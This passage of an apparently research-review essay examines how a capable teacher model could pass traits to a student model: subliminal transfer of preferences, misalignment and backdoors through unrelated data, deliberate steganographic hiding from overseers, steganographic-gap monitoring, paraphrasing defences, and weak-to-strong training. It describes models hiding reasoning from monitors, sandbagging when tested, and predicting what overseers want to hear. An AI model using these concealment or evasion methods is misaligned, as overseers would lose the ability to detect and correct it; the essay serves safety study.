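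The qualification is serious, but "artifact" may be too strong a word. Training updated all the weights in the digit networks, and the teacher's skill still passed to the student, though the student learned from output numbers, which carry more information than sampled text. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can say whether the GPT-4.1 results depended on low-rank training. Even if LoRA is the cause, the effect is still a practical problem because LoRA is commonly used.

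Nief and colleagues also found that transfer depends on context. They trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher that favored wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. Tested under the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in up to 98% of its answers. Under Qwen's usual prompt, the figure was about 1%, lower than the untrained model's 9%. This sensitivity makes accidental transfer less likely to show up in use, but a safety team could also test the public model under one prompt, find nothing, and release it to customers who use another.

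### How far the effect reaches

The replication by van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the basic finding in openly available models, but the effect varied by model and by preference. Each teacher wrote 30,000 answers, which the researchers filtered and cut to 10,000. The effect was strong in Qwen, weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral. Nobody knows why Ministral is so resistant. Preferences for politicians passed more strongly than preferences for animals. A Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Some preferences had the opposite effect. For example, students of elephant-loving teachers named elephants less often than the control did.

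Chess moves carried traits too, though generally less well than numbers. Cutting the numbers from three digits to one made the effect stronger, although the researchers had expected shorter numbers to leave less room for a hidden signal. Training also damaged the Qwen student in the animal tests, where the share of its answers that just named one animal, as asked, fell from about 99% to about 50%. An ordinary quality check might catch a change that large, even if it didn't reveal the cause.

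More data makes the transfer stronger and more exact. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, found that a small dataset often passes on a trait similar to the intended one. For example, a teacher that loves tigers can produce a student that likes lions. The right animal stood out from all the alternatives for 2 of 16 teachers with 1,000 examples, and for 14 with 40,000. The improvement depended on the number of different examples, since repeating a small set more often did not have the same effect.

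The same researchers prompted a teacher to be evil and trained students on its filtered, off-topic output. On 300 test questions, a control student's answers were unsafe 2.0% of the time. The rate rose to 10.7% for students trained on 10,000 examples, 23.0% for 20,000 and 33.7% for 40,000. These figures come from AI judges; human judges put the last one slightly higher, at 38%. A laboratory that trains on a small part of a dataset and finds nothing wrong could therefore miss a problem that appears when it trains on all of it.

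Nature Asia reports that the original researchers considered their traits simplistic and wanted to know whether complex ones could transfer. Later work suggests that some can. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that teachers passed on better letter counting, a tendency to hack in tasks where the model acts by itself, and a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. All three results were sensitive to the exact setup. Dong and colleagues found that students became better at school maths after training only on numbers from a teacher trained in it.

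Giving the teacher and student different base models doesn't fully prevent transfer either. Dong and colleagues saw some transfer between model families after subtracting the changes that an ordinary teacher from the same family would cause. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) studies deliberate poisoning of training data, using prompts more open-ended than requests for numbers. It reports that attitudes passed from two teacher models to four student models in nearly all combinations. This may be a different process from the one in the number lists, because open-ended prose has room for slight choices of emphasis that any model can pick up. The safety team still has reason for concern, because the internal model writes mostly prose.

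The oddest result came from data that no teacher model had produced. In a preliminary note from November 2026, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo started with lists of numbers from an ordinary random-number function. For each number, they estimated how much training on it would push Meta's small Llama model towards or away from naming elephants as its favourite animal. They then trained a fresh copy on the same lists but skipped the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest away from elephants. The share of answers naming elephants rose from 17% to 80%. Skipping numbers at random left the share at about 18% to 21%, while skipping the numbers that pushed towards elephants reduced it almost to zero.

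The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model. Numbers chosen using estimates from the untrained model raised the elephant rate only to 25–28%, so choosing well depended on knowing the particular student after it had begun to learn. Still, the note extends the problem to teachers that write nothing. Such a teacher could, in principle, change a student's preferences just by selecting among harmless random examples, and inspecting the examples would not reveal it.

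### Aligned and misaligned teachers

If dispositions pass through unrelated data, good ones should pass too. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (May 2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared how good and bad dispositions transfer. To make a bad teacher, they fine-tuned an aligned model on one narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice. The student began as a copy of the aligned model and learned from the bad teacher on harmless prompts. In runs where the teacher wrote the answers, another model removed any that looked misaligned.

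With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the teachers gave answers that were coherent but misaligned 83.3% of the time, and the original model 6.7%. The students came out in between:

| How the student learned | Misaligned answers after general prompts | Misaligned answers after maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Writing its own text, which the teacher scored | 67.2% | 24.5% |
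| Matching the teacher's full output probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The middle row is on-policy distillation. In a separate test on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, the researchers removed misaligned answers from the student's own writing before it could learn from them, but the student ended up about as misaligned as it did without the filtering. In another test, the Llama student learned to match the teacher's probabilities on the correct maths answers supplied with the problems. No AI had written those answers, yet the student still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time. How much of the disposition the student picks up depends on the text. Maths passed on far less of it than general prompts did, despite having more than six times as many examples. But the teacher determines which kinds of misbehaviour the student picks up. When the researchers paired one bad teacher with answers from a model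 that was misaligned in a different way, the student's pattern of misbehaviour followed the teacher's.

In the reverse test, Askin and colleagues trained already misaligned students with an aligned teacher. All three methods reduced misbehaviour almost to the original model's level. This transfer was more complete than in the other direction, where misaligned teachers passed on only part of their misalignment.

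The aligned teacher's stronger effect does not show that good influence is naturally stronger. The researchers suggest that their models had already received extensive safety training, in which case the aligned teacher was restoring an old habit while the misaligned one had to create a new one. The researchers also filtered the misaligned teacher's text to remove the behaviour it might have taught, but did not filter the aligned teacher's text. Tice and colleagues found a similar imbalance with documents about AI, in models that had no earlier safety training, so habit may not be the whole explanation. However, their documents described the behaviour openly, which is a different route of influence.

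The laboratory's choice of teacher matters even when the training data is dull material such as maths solutions. A reliably aligned internal model could improve the public model through that data, while one with a hidden fault could harm it, and the safety team would see the same subject matter in either case.

### Attempts to block the transfer

Filtering the data more strictly can help only if overseers know what to look for. Removing the harmful component from each training step worked perfectly in the digit network, but Kitkana and Arora could do this only because they knew which trait to measure. Overseers of a real student would first have to discover the trait, perhaps with one of the methods that try to describe a model's hidden traits in words.

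Liminal training doesn't require that knowledge. In September 2026 Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested it on five models with between 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. The method adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

loss = imitation loss + λ × (distance between the original model's output probabilities and the student's).

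The weight λ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. This keeps the student close to its original behaviour early on, when it seems to pick up much of the unwanted trait, and lets it change more later to learn the task.

On number lists, ordinary training raised the average probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal by 3.0 percentage points, while liminal training raised it by 0.2. For one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, liminal training reduced the increase from 9.1 points to 0.1. On written reasoning about school maths problems, it reduced the average increase from 3.32 points to 0.85. Gemma remained the most susceptible, though its increase fell from 13.32 points to 4.14.

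Accuracy on the maths problems rose slightly less on average with liminal training (22.2 points) than without it (23.0). Three of the five models did at least as well with the penalty, but Llama-3-8B gained 7.3 points less. A stronger penalty suppresses more of the trait but, past some point, also more of the learning, and applying it late works worse than applying it early.

Yanagisawa and colleagues compared this with two simpler remedies. When they reworded the prompts in the dataset, students still picked up the trait in many cases. Freezing the model's early layers only partly reduced the transfer, and maths performance suffered more as they froze more layers. In another test, the teacher reasoned in French, and students trained with the new method learned much of the maths while still answering English questions in English.

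These results are encouraging for mild traits, but the method has already failed in one setting. In the digit network, where the unwanted trait was the student's accuracy, Kitkana and Arora found that liminal training reduced it only from 55% to 49%. The penalty slowed the transfer at first, but the student caught up as the penalty faded. The signal in the output numbers may be too strong for the method. The trials on language models tested only animal preferences and a habit of answering in French, so it is not yet known whether liminal training would limit the transfer of misalignment. Because it ties the student to its original behaviour in general, it might also limit improvements that a developer wanted the student to learn from an aligned teacher.

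### Kinship and the teacher cap

The strongest known condition for transfer is that the teacher and student are closely related models. Even teachers weak enough to satisfy any capability cap can pass on traits. A network that can only read digits can pass on a hidden skill, and a 7-billion-parameter model can pass on a preference for cats.

A cap might even lead a laboratory to make the riskier choice. Suppose the safety team rules out the large internal model as too capable. The convenient replacement is an earlier version of the public model, which is weaker, already available and built on the same base model as the student. If that earlier version has picked up a fault, the shared base makes it easier for the fault to pass to the student. Oskar Hollinsworth, a research engineer at the safety organisation FAR.AI who reviewed the Nature paper, told Live Science that he considers accidents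 more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies.

A very large teacher and a small student, by contrast, can't have the same starting weights, because they have different numbers of weights. A superintelligent teacher would probably be much larger than its student, so this channel could well be weaker there than between two versions of one modest model. The exception is a student whose starting weights are derived from the teacher's. Kitkana and Arora point out that developers often create students this way because it improves the results. The safety team would therefore need to know where the public model's starting weights came from, as well as who wrote its lessons.

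Choosing a teacher from an unrelated base model addresses the cause more directly than a cap does. It would have prevented most of the transfers that Cloud and colleagues observed, without reducing the teacher's ability. However, the laboratory would have to train a second base model or rely on another company's, whose history it may know less about. The transfers between model families also show that some influence would remain, and traits could still pass through the ordinary meaning of the text. Combining a change of base model with liminal training and tests on the full dataset would probably give more protection, though nobody seems to have tried all three together.

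The teacher's capability could still matter if the teacher exploited the channel on purpose. Long and Paulo chose their numbers by a routine calculation, but they could measure how the student responded to each one. A teacher without that access would have to predict the responses, and a highly capable teacher might predict them much better than a weak one.

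## Content a capable teacher could hide on purpose

Subliminal learning can happen without the teacher intending it, but a teacher could also influence its student deliberately by choosing words, labels or examples that carry content its overseers would not notice. This would require a motive to hide something, the skill to hide it and a student that responds to it. Researchers have found partial evidence of each in separate experiments, but nobody seems to have shown a teacher model combining them on its own initiative.

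### Motive, skill and a responsive student

Ordinary training can give a model a motive to hide its reasoning, even if the model has no secret plan. If training rewards right answers but penalizes showing a forbidden kind of reasoning, the model scores best by using that reasoning where the monitor can't see it. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) lists experiments in which models hid their reasoning after fine-tuning, after reinforcement learning (training by reward), under pressure from monitors, or because someone gave them a code to use. In each case, the concealment served the task at hand. To try to shape another model's values, a teacher would need aims that extend well beyond its task, and it is conjecture that a teacher would have such aims.

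Some models can hide messages in their answers and read them back, but their ability varies widely. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, told three small commercial models to do this with short messages in 7,200 ordinary-looking answers. On one set of 158 answers that contained a message, Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash recovered 157, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Anthropic's Claude-Haiku-4.5 one. Gemini had written 153 of those answers, so it may simply have been good at recognizing its own habits. When the researchers explained how to extract the hidden symbols in a smaller set of 72, Claude's score rose from 5 to 57, so much of its difficulty had been not knowing how to find them.

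Tailor and colleagues also found 706 answers with messages in patterns that the instructions had not spelled out. Gemini wrote nearly all of them. In 168 cases, a program could reconstruct a message that the model reading the text had missed. A safety team that asks a second model to find hidden content would therefore miss some of it.

A student weaker than its overseers could still respond to content they can't read. It might hold a key they lack. Or it may not need to read the content at all, because training changes its weights whether or not it could explain what the lesson contained. Long and Paulo's elephant experiment worked this way, as does the deliberate poisoning of training data, but people chose the data in both cases. Whether a teacher could do the same without human help is unknown.

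### The classical definition of hidden content

*LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) defines steganography as hiding both a message and the fact that it exists. Encryption hides only what the message says, so an observer can still see that there is a secret message. In the standard illustration, from Gustavus Simmons in the 1980s, two prisoners plan an escape by letter while a warden reads everything they write. They succeed only if their letters look ordinary.

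Christian Cachin later made "look like" precise. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of innocent texts and P₁ that of texts with something hidden in them. The scheme is ε-secure if

D(P₁‖P₀) = Σ P₁(z) log [P₁(z)/P₀(z)] ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over all possible texts z. D measures how far apart the two distributions are, and it is zero only when they are identical. Suppose that half the texts a warden sees are innocent. The best possible test then guesses right with probability (1 + T)/2, where T, another measure of distance, is at most √(ε/2). With ε = 0.02, T can't exceed 0.1, so the warden is right at most 55% of the time.

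That is for one text, and a teacher writes many. If the lessons are independent of each other, their values of D add up, so 10,000 lessons at 0.02 each total 200, which is too large for the formula to guarantee that the hidden content is hard to detect. But a perfectly secure scheme has ε = 0, so its total stays at zero however many lessons the teacher writes. Such schemes exist, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) describes provably secure methods that work with ordinary language models.

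The definition also has a practical flaw, because the warden has to know P₀. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem. To collect innocent examples of a model's written reasoning, the warden would first have to decide which examples are innocent, which is what the warden is trying to find out. Lessons from a suspect teacher pose the same problem. The safety team can't compare them with what the internal model would have written if it were hiding nothing, and another model's lessons would differ for harmless reasons.

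### Measuring hidden content by its use

Anwar and colleagues look at how much a text helps whoever receives it. If the text hides a message meant to be used, a party who can decode it should get more help than an equally capable party who can't. They call the first party the Receiver and the second, a trusted model without the key, the Sentinel. Both attempt a task with and without the text.

Let X be the task, Y the correct answer and Z the suspect text. U(Y | X) is the best average score a party can reach from the task alone, and U(Y | X, Z) the best it can reach with the text as well. The text's usable information for that party is the improvement:

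I(Z → Y) = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X).

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two parties' improvements, and dividing by the Receiver's improvement puts it on a common scale:

Δ = I_Receiver − I_Sentinel,  Δ̃ = 1 − I_Sentinel / I_Receiver.

Suppose the Receiver and the Sentinel both score 50% without the text. With it, the Receiver scores 90% and the Sentinel 60%. The gap is 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points, and the normalised gap is 30/40 = 0.75, meaning that the Sentinel misses three quarters of the benefit the Receiver gets from the text. This calculation doesn't require knowing what innocent text looks like.

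Because current models hide things poorly, the researchers had to simulate concealment or train it in. As they scrambled more of the reasoning shown to the Sentinel, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. They also trained a small model to reason in code words. The gap was 0.92 with a Sentinel given none of the code words and 0.29 with one given half. With more time to think, a Sentinel worked out the code more often and the gap narrowed.

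In a further test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in cipher. The gap grew with the amount of training, as expected, but GPT-5 did worse as a Sentinel than GPT-4.1. They suggest that a model from the same family can partly decode the cipher, or that GPT-5's stricter guardrails interfered. If the first explanation is right, a safety team might do better with a Sentinel from the teacher's model family than with the most capable one available.

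The researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications so that the tone of each summary signalled which decision to make. An untrained model read the signal as well as the trained one, with both reaching 88% accuracy. Because there was no positive gap between them, the signal didn't count as hidden under this definition. But a tired human reviewer could still easily have missed it, and a student would have learned from it.

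The result also depends heavily on which tasks are tested. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message produces no gap on any of them, though a longer list leaves fewer such messages. A message may also become useful only when combined with a fact absent from the test, or only long after the test. A Receiver that suspects it is being tested could also deliberately underperform to make the gap disappear.

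Unequal ability causes the opposite mistake, a false alarm. In one of the paper's examples there is no message, only a noisy clue. A competent Receiver scores 69% with it and a Sentinel too weak to use it scores 50%, so the measure shows a gap of 19 points even though nobody has hidden anything. When the Receiver is a weak student, the Sentinel has to match the student, not the teacher, and the safety team may well have a trusted model of that level. The problem would seem fatal if the Receiver were itself superintelligent, since no trusted model could match it. The teacher's greater ability therefore doesn't undermine this part of the method, though it does make it harder to guess which task to test. Applying the method to lessons is also untested, because the experiments used texts that a model reads and then acts on, whereas lessons change a model through training. The safety team would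 probably have to train both models on the lessons and compare what each had gained.

### How much would fit

The amount a teacher could hide depends on how many choices it has that overseers can't tell apart. Suppose the internal model writes 10,000 answers and has two equally acceptable wordings for each. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions of the dataset, all equally good, and picking one of them conveys

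log₂(2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) = 10,000 bits.

At eight bits a character, that is 1,250 characters, or roughly 200 words of English.

Now suppose that it supplies 10,000 yes-or-no labels, and that up to 1% can be wrong without anyone noticing. The teacher can choose which 100 labels to get wrong in

C(10,000, 100) = 10,000! / (100! × 9,900!) ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁴¹

ways, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 803. Using fewer than 100 errors adds almost nothing. So the labels could carry about 800 bits, or 100 characters.

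Two wordings per answer is a low estimate. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured the total unpredictability of a small Llama model's answers and found about 520 bits per answer on maths questions and 780 on general requests. Over 10,000 answers, that comes to between 5 and 8 million bits, which is the upper limit on what a scheme could hide while perfectly imitating how this model normally writes.

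These figures are all upper limits, because they assume that the teacher uses every choice for the message and that the receiver makes no errors. To read the 800 bits, a student would have to identify which labels were wrong, and if it could do that it would hardly need the labels. Any noise forces the teacher to repeat bits, and repeating each one ten times cuts 10,000 bits to 1,000. Most importantly, training adjusts the student's weights a little on each example, which is different from reading a message, and most of the teacher's arbitrary choices would probably cancel out or leave no trace in the student's behaviour.

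Even a few bits can do a lot of harm. A teacher might need millions to describe a new skill, but it needs only one to select between two behaviors the student has already learned.

### Rewriting the lessons

Overseers can try to remove messages hidden in the wording of answers by having a trusted model paraphrase each answer, keeping only its meaning. Roger and Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research, tested this in 2023. They wrote programs that used language models to hide random messages in answers as well as they could. GPT-3.5 then paraphrased the answers, which in most tests came from the stronger GPT-4. Almost always, fewer than 2 bits per answer got through, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Paraphrasing added only about 5% to the price and barely affected the maths answers, but it lowered quality on general requests by about 8%.

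They were concerned with a model hiding its reasoning from one step to the next, and 2 bits is very little for that. But the bits add up across a training set. At 2 bits an answer, 10,000 paraphrased answers could still carry 20,000 bits, twice as many as in the two-wordings example.

In 2026, Anwar and colleagues tested paraphrasing again on harder cases. They trained models to write loan summaries that secretly signalled a fact the summaries did not state, and to read the signal back. Two of the signals were in the formatting, two in the wording and two in the meaning. Before the summaries were paraphrased, the models decided every case correctly. Without the signal, the honest clues in the summaries were enough to decide about 70% of cases correctly.

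| Where the signal lay | Accuracy after gentle rewriting | Accuracy after aggressive rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 95–100% |

The aggressive rewriter also distorted more of the summaries, about 16% compared with 3% for the gentle one, according to a judging model. In one case it reported a year's expenses as a month's, which overstated them by a factor of twelve. A student trained on such text would learn the rewriter's mistakes.

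Paraphrasing doesn't remove signals carried in the meaning, because a good paraphrase preserves meaning. *Conceptual Steganography* (2026) reports that messages carried by the way a model reasons through a problem also survive paraphrasing. It proposes a rewriter that is given the feature carrying the message and makes that feature uniform, but the overseers would have to find the feature first. Anwar and colleagues avoided that requirement by training a rewriter to shrink the steganographic gap. It nearly eliminated the gap for their code words by making the reasoning plain to the Sentinel. However, they trained it on a known task, which a safety team facing an unknown message would not have.

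The choice of examples is even harder to deal with. Roger and Greenblatt point out that if the internal model illustrates an idea with one of a thousand suitable cases, a weaker rewriter may see that the choice could mean something and still be unable to find an equally good replacement. Rewriting each answer also doesn't change which questions were selected, and a yes-or-no label has no wording to change. The safety team could pick the questions itself and have a trusted model redo some of the labels, but each choice it takes back reduces what the teacher can contribute.

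Anthropic has used paraphrasing as a test as well as a defence, and according to Anwar and colleagues it is the only leading laboratory to have publicly reported checks for encoded reasoning. It trains one copy of a base model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrase. If their performance differed greatly, that would suggest the original contained something hidden. A safety team would want to run a similar test on a teacher's lessons, but either result is ambiguous. If the two copies do equally well, the hidden content may have survived the paraphrasing, and if the second does worse, the paraphrasing may have damaged sound reasoning.

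### Where the teacher's lead comes in

The more capable a teacher is than its overseers, the more choices it should have that look the same to them. In a proof or a piece of software they barely follow, two versions may look equivalent but differ in ways the teacher understands. The number of bits it could hide grows slowly with the number of versions, so going from 2 to 1,024 indistinguishable versions of each answer raises the limit only from 1 bit to 10 per answer. Undetected errors matter more. If overseers missed 5% of wrong labels in the earlier dataset instead of 1%, the limit would rise from about 800 bits to about 2,860.

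The teacher's lead also weakens paraphrasing. A trusted rewriter has to be too weak to read the hidden content and pass it on, so it falls further behind as teachers improve. Roger and Greenblatt warn that with a wide enough lead, rewriting might damage the text too much to be worthwhile. They also give a rough formula for messages that a rewriter removes whenever it detects them. If the reader and the rewriter each detect an n-bit message a fraction q of the time, independently, about nq(1 − q) bits get through on average. With separate rates r for the reader and p for the rewriter, this becomes nr(1 − p). For a 30-bit message, r = p = 0.5 gives 7.5 bits, and lowering the rewriter's rate to 0.1 gives 13.5. A low r would protect a weak student that had to detect the message itself, but a student that responds through training may not have that protection.

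No published measurement seems to show how much more a teacher can hide as its lead over its overseers grows, so the case rests on argument. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* states that more capable language models make hidden text harder to notice, but it offers this as a reason to study the subject and gives no measured trend. Tailor and colleagues found large differences between models but did not compare those differences with the models' general ability. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, part of a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, treats whether models can hide information in their outputs as an open question. A direct test would hold the student and the overseers fixed, vary the teacher, and record how much changed in the student without the overseers noticing.

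A teacher can hide some content without a capability lead. Roger and Greenblatt's programs used models from 2023 to hide messages, and the provably secure schemes need only an ordinary language model and a shared key. A teacher under the cap could use either method. A cap seems more likely to help against content that depends on understanding the subject better than the overseers do, or on predicting how a particular student will respond to a lesson.

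## Training a stronger model with a weaker supervisor

Overseers would cap a teacher's capability because nobody can vouch for its aims. They might instead try to make those aims trustworthy. If a safety team could reliably train a model far more capable than itself to do what the team intends, that model might be a safe teacher, and the case for a cap would be much weaker. But the training would have to rely on the team's own judgements of good and bad work, and some of those judgements would be wrong on hard material.

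In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model takes the place of the human supervisor. The experimenters know the right answers, so they can see how many of the weaker model's mistakes the strong model repeats.

### OpenAI's experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced experiments in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, part of OpenAI's Superalignment project. They thought this might work because a model that can write complicated code probably already has some idea of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only has to indicate what existing knowledge the model should use, rather than teach it anything new.

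For each task they compared three models. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, which made it the weak supervisor, and had it label examples it had not seen. They fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on the correct labels, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. This last score is the ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from the supervisor's score to the ceiling that the weakly trained model covers:

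PGR = (weakly trained score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score).

If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the strong model trained on its labels gets 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, then the PGR is 15/30 = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the strong model is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

Because PGR is a ratio, the same score can represent improvements of very different sizes. If the ceiling in the example above were 62%, an improvement of one percentage point would also give a PGR of 0.5. The score also doesn't show which mistakes remain, and the damage done by a teacher with a 25% error rate could depend heavily on which answers are wrong. Measuring a ceiling requires correct labels, which nobody would have for work that no person can judge. Overseers of a superintelligent model therefore could not calculate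 its PGR on the tasks that worried them most.

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. The language tasks were 22 standard sets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the mood of a text. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best move. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred, using the data OpenAI used to build ChatGPT's reward models.

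| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even across very wide gaps, and often above 0.5 for the largest models | Rewarding the model's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 across small gaps | Training through intermediate sizes |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Further training on the text of the conversations, without the preferences |

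In almost every combination, the strong model beat its supervisor, which is surprising because it was trained only to imitate the supervisor. As the strong model got larger, the performance gap recovered (PGR) rose on the language tasks but fell on chess. The experiment gives no way to tell which trend would extend to a superintelligent model.

Reward modelling matters most for teaching because a reward model scores answers, which is part of a teacher's job. It was also the task on which weak supervision worked worst. The extra training on conversations raised the PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without improvements.

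### Letting the strong model disagree

Their most successful improvement pays the strong model for sticking to its own opinion. In ordinary training, the target for each yes-or-no question is the supervisor's probability that the answer is yes. The confidence loss replaces it with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × the strong model's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1.

Training then minimises the cross-entropy between the model's probability and this target, the same kind of loss that distillation uses. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest models and 0.5 for the others.

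Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 0.3 probability of being true and a large strong model gives it 0.9. Plain training would pull the strong model towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the model keeps answering yes. Early in training, while α is small, the model presumably learns from the labels which question it is supposed to answer. As α grows, it relies more on its own predictions.

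With the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model, this method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For smaller strong models, it did slightly worse than plain training. It also assumes that half the answers should be yes, and moves the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counts as a yes. That suited these tasks because the researchers had balanced them, but someone screening lessons for sabotage would hope that very few were sabotaged and wouldn't know the actual proportion.

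Another, more basic assumption is that the strong model is right when it confidently disagrees with its supervisor. That seems fair for a question about common sense. But if the model's confident answers served some purpose of its own, the same term in the loss would reinforce them.

For chess, Burns and colleagues tried a chain of models instead. The supervisor labels puzzles for a slightly larger model, which labels new puzzles for a larger one, and so on through two intermediate sizes to the largest. Christiano's ALBA also works in stages. To see why stages might help, suppose the supervisor solves 40% of puzzles and the large model could solve at most 80%. If training the large model directly on the supervisor's labels recovers a tenth of that gap, it reaches 44%. Suppose instead that the supervisor first trains a middle-sized model that could solve at most 60%. If that model recovers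 half of its smaller gap, it reaches 50%. If the large model then learns from it and recovers two-fifths of the distance from 50% to 80%, it reaches 62%.

Those figures are invented, but the real results followed the same pattern, and the benefit was greatest for the largest models. The chain helped only a little on the language tasks in preliminary tests, and it didn't help at all on reward modelling, the task most like a teacher's work. That makes sense, because small steps are useful only where a wide gap was hurting performance.

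### Why a model can be better than its labels

The strong model improves on its supervisor to the extent that it fails to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues checked this by counting how often the two gave the same wrong answer. Larger strong models shared fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy those errors. The errors of a much smaller pretrained model seem rather hard for a larger one to fit, at least from a limited amount of data.

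Theorists have made the idea exact. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, on certain assumptions, a strong model beats its supervisor by at least the amount of their disagreement. The version for squared error is easy to follow. Let t be the list of true answers, w the supervisor's labels, and s the answers the strong model settles on. Suppose that s is the closest it can get to w, that it would be able to give the true answers t, and that it can also give any blend of two lists of answers that it can give. Geometry then guarantees that

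‖s − t‖² ≤ ‖w − t‖² − ‖w − s‖².

The left side is the strong model's error. The right side is the supervisor's error minus the misfit, which is the part of the labels that the strong model couldn't reproduce.

If the truth is at the point (0, 0) and the supervisor's labels are at (3, 4), the supervisor's squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. A strong model that can only move along the horizontal axis can get no closer to the labels than (3, 0), where its misfit (the squared distance to the labels) is 16 and its squared error is 9. It reproduces the horizontal part of the supervisor's error but not the vertical part, which it can't represent. If the model becomes capable enough to reach any point in the plane, it matches the labels at (3, 4), so its misfit falls to 0 and its squared error rises to 25, the same as the supervisor's.

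A superintelligent teacher could be hard to supervise because a system that models the world better also models people better, including the mistakes they make when they label data. It might learn to predict what its overseers would say and give that answer, a failure that alignment researchers call the human simulator. Overseers would find this hard to notice because they would agree with nearly everything the teacher told them.

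Burns and colleagues tested how a strong model's performance depends on how easily it can copy its supervisor. In a simplified set-up, they gave the strong model every feature the supervisor used, so that it could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. It hardly improved on those answers. When they replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the strong model became far more accurate than its labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn. When the errors fell on the longest questions, the model quickly learned to copy them. People are probably more prone to that kind of error than to random ones.

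In the most extreme test, each question ended with a sentence that gave the supervisor's opinion, which was the answer the strong model was supposed to copy, and asked what the model thought. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, though with the confidence loss it stayed well above zero on a few tasks. A superhuman model might be able to work out its overseers' opinion without being told.

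A very large supply of labels can do similar harm. With unlimited data, a strong model trained only to match its supervisor should eventually match it perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study this in linear regression, where a model fits a weighted sum of its inputs. They train one model on noisy data and a second on the first one's predictions, using the same design and training rule for both. The second can still outperform the first if it has enough labels to learn from, but not so many that it picks up the first model's noise. They also cite a large study of distillation in language models, in which adding labels eventually eliminated the advantage even when the model learning from them had much more capacity.

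So a safety team that distrusts its own labels might do well to use fewer of them or stop training early, but it would have to know when to stop. Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the best moment would have added about 0.15 to the PGR on the language tasks and about 0.05 on reward modelling, but they could identify that moment only by looking at the correct answers. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) concludes that, in its framework, weak training does not give a consistent estimate of the true answer, meaning one that gets closer to the truth as data accumulates. It offers a procedure with better guarantees, but nobody could carry it out in practice.

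None of these theorems should be treated as a forecast, because they concern simple models and, as *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) notes, much of the earlier theory doesn't guarantee that ordinary training methods would achieve the gains it describes. The experiments may also make the method look more effective than it is, for a reason unrelated to copying. The strong models were trained on a great deal of human writing, which probably included correct answers to similar questions. There would be no such examples of a superhuman skill, so overseers might find it harder to draw out.

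Burns and colleagues ran one small experiment that avoids this difficulty. AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, labelled pictures for a modern vision model that had never seen a labelled one. The modern model reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.415. Weak labels can therefore draw out knowledge that the strong model acquired without human answers to copy, though people are also good at recognising objects in photographs.

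### When something else stands out more than the truth

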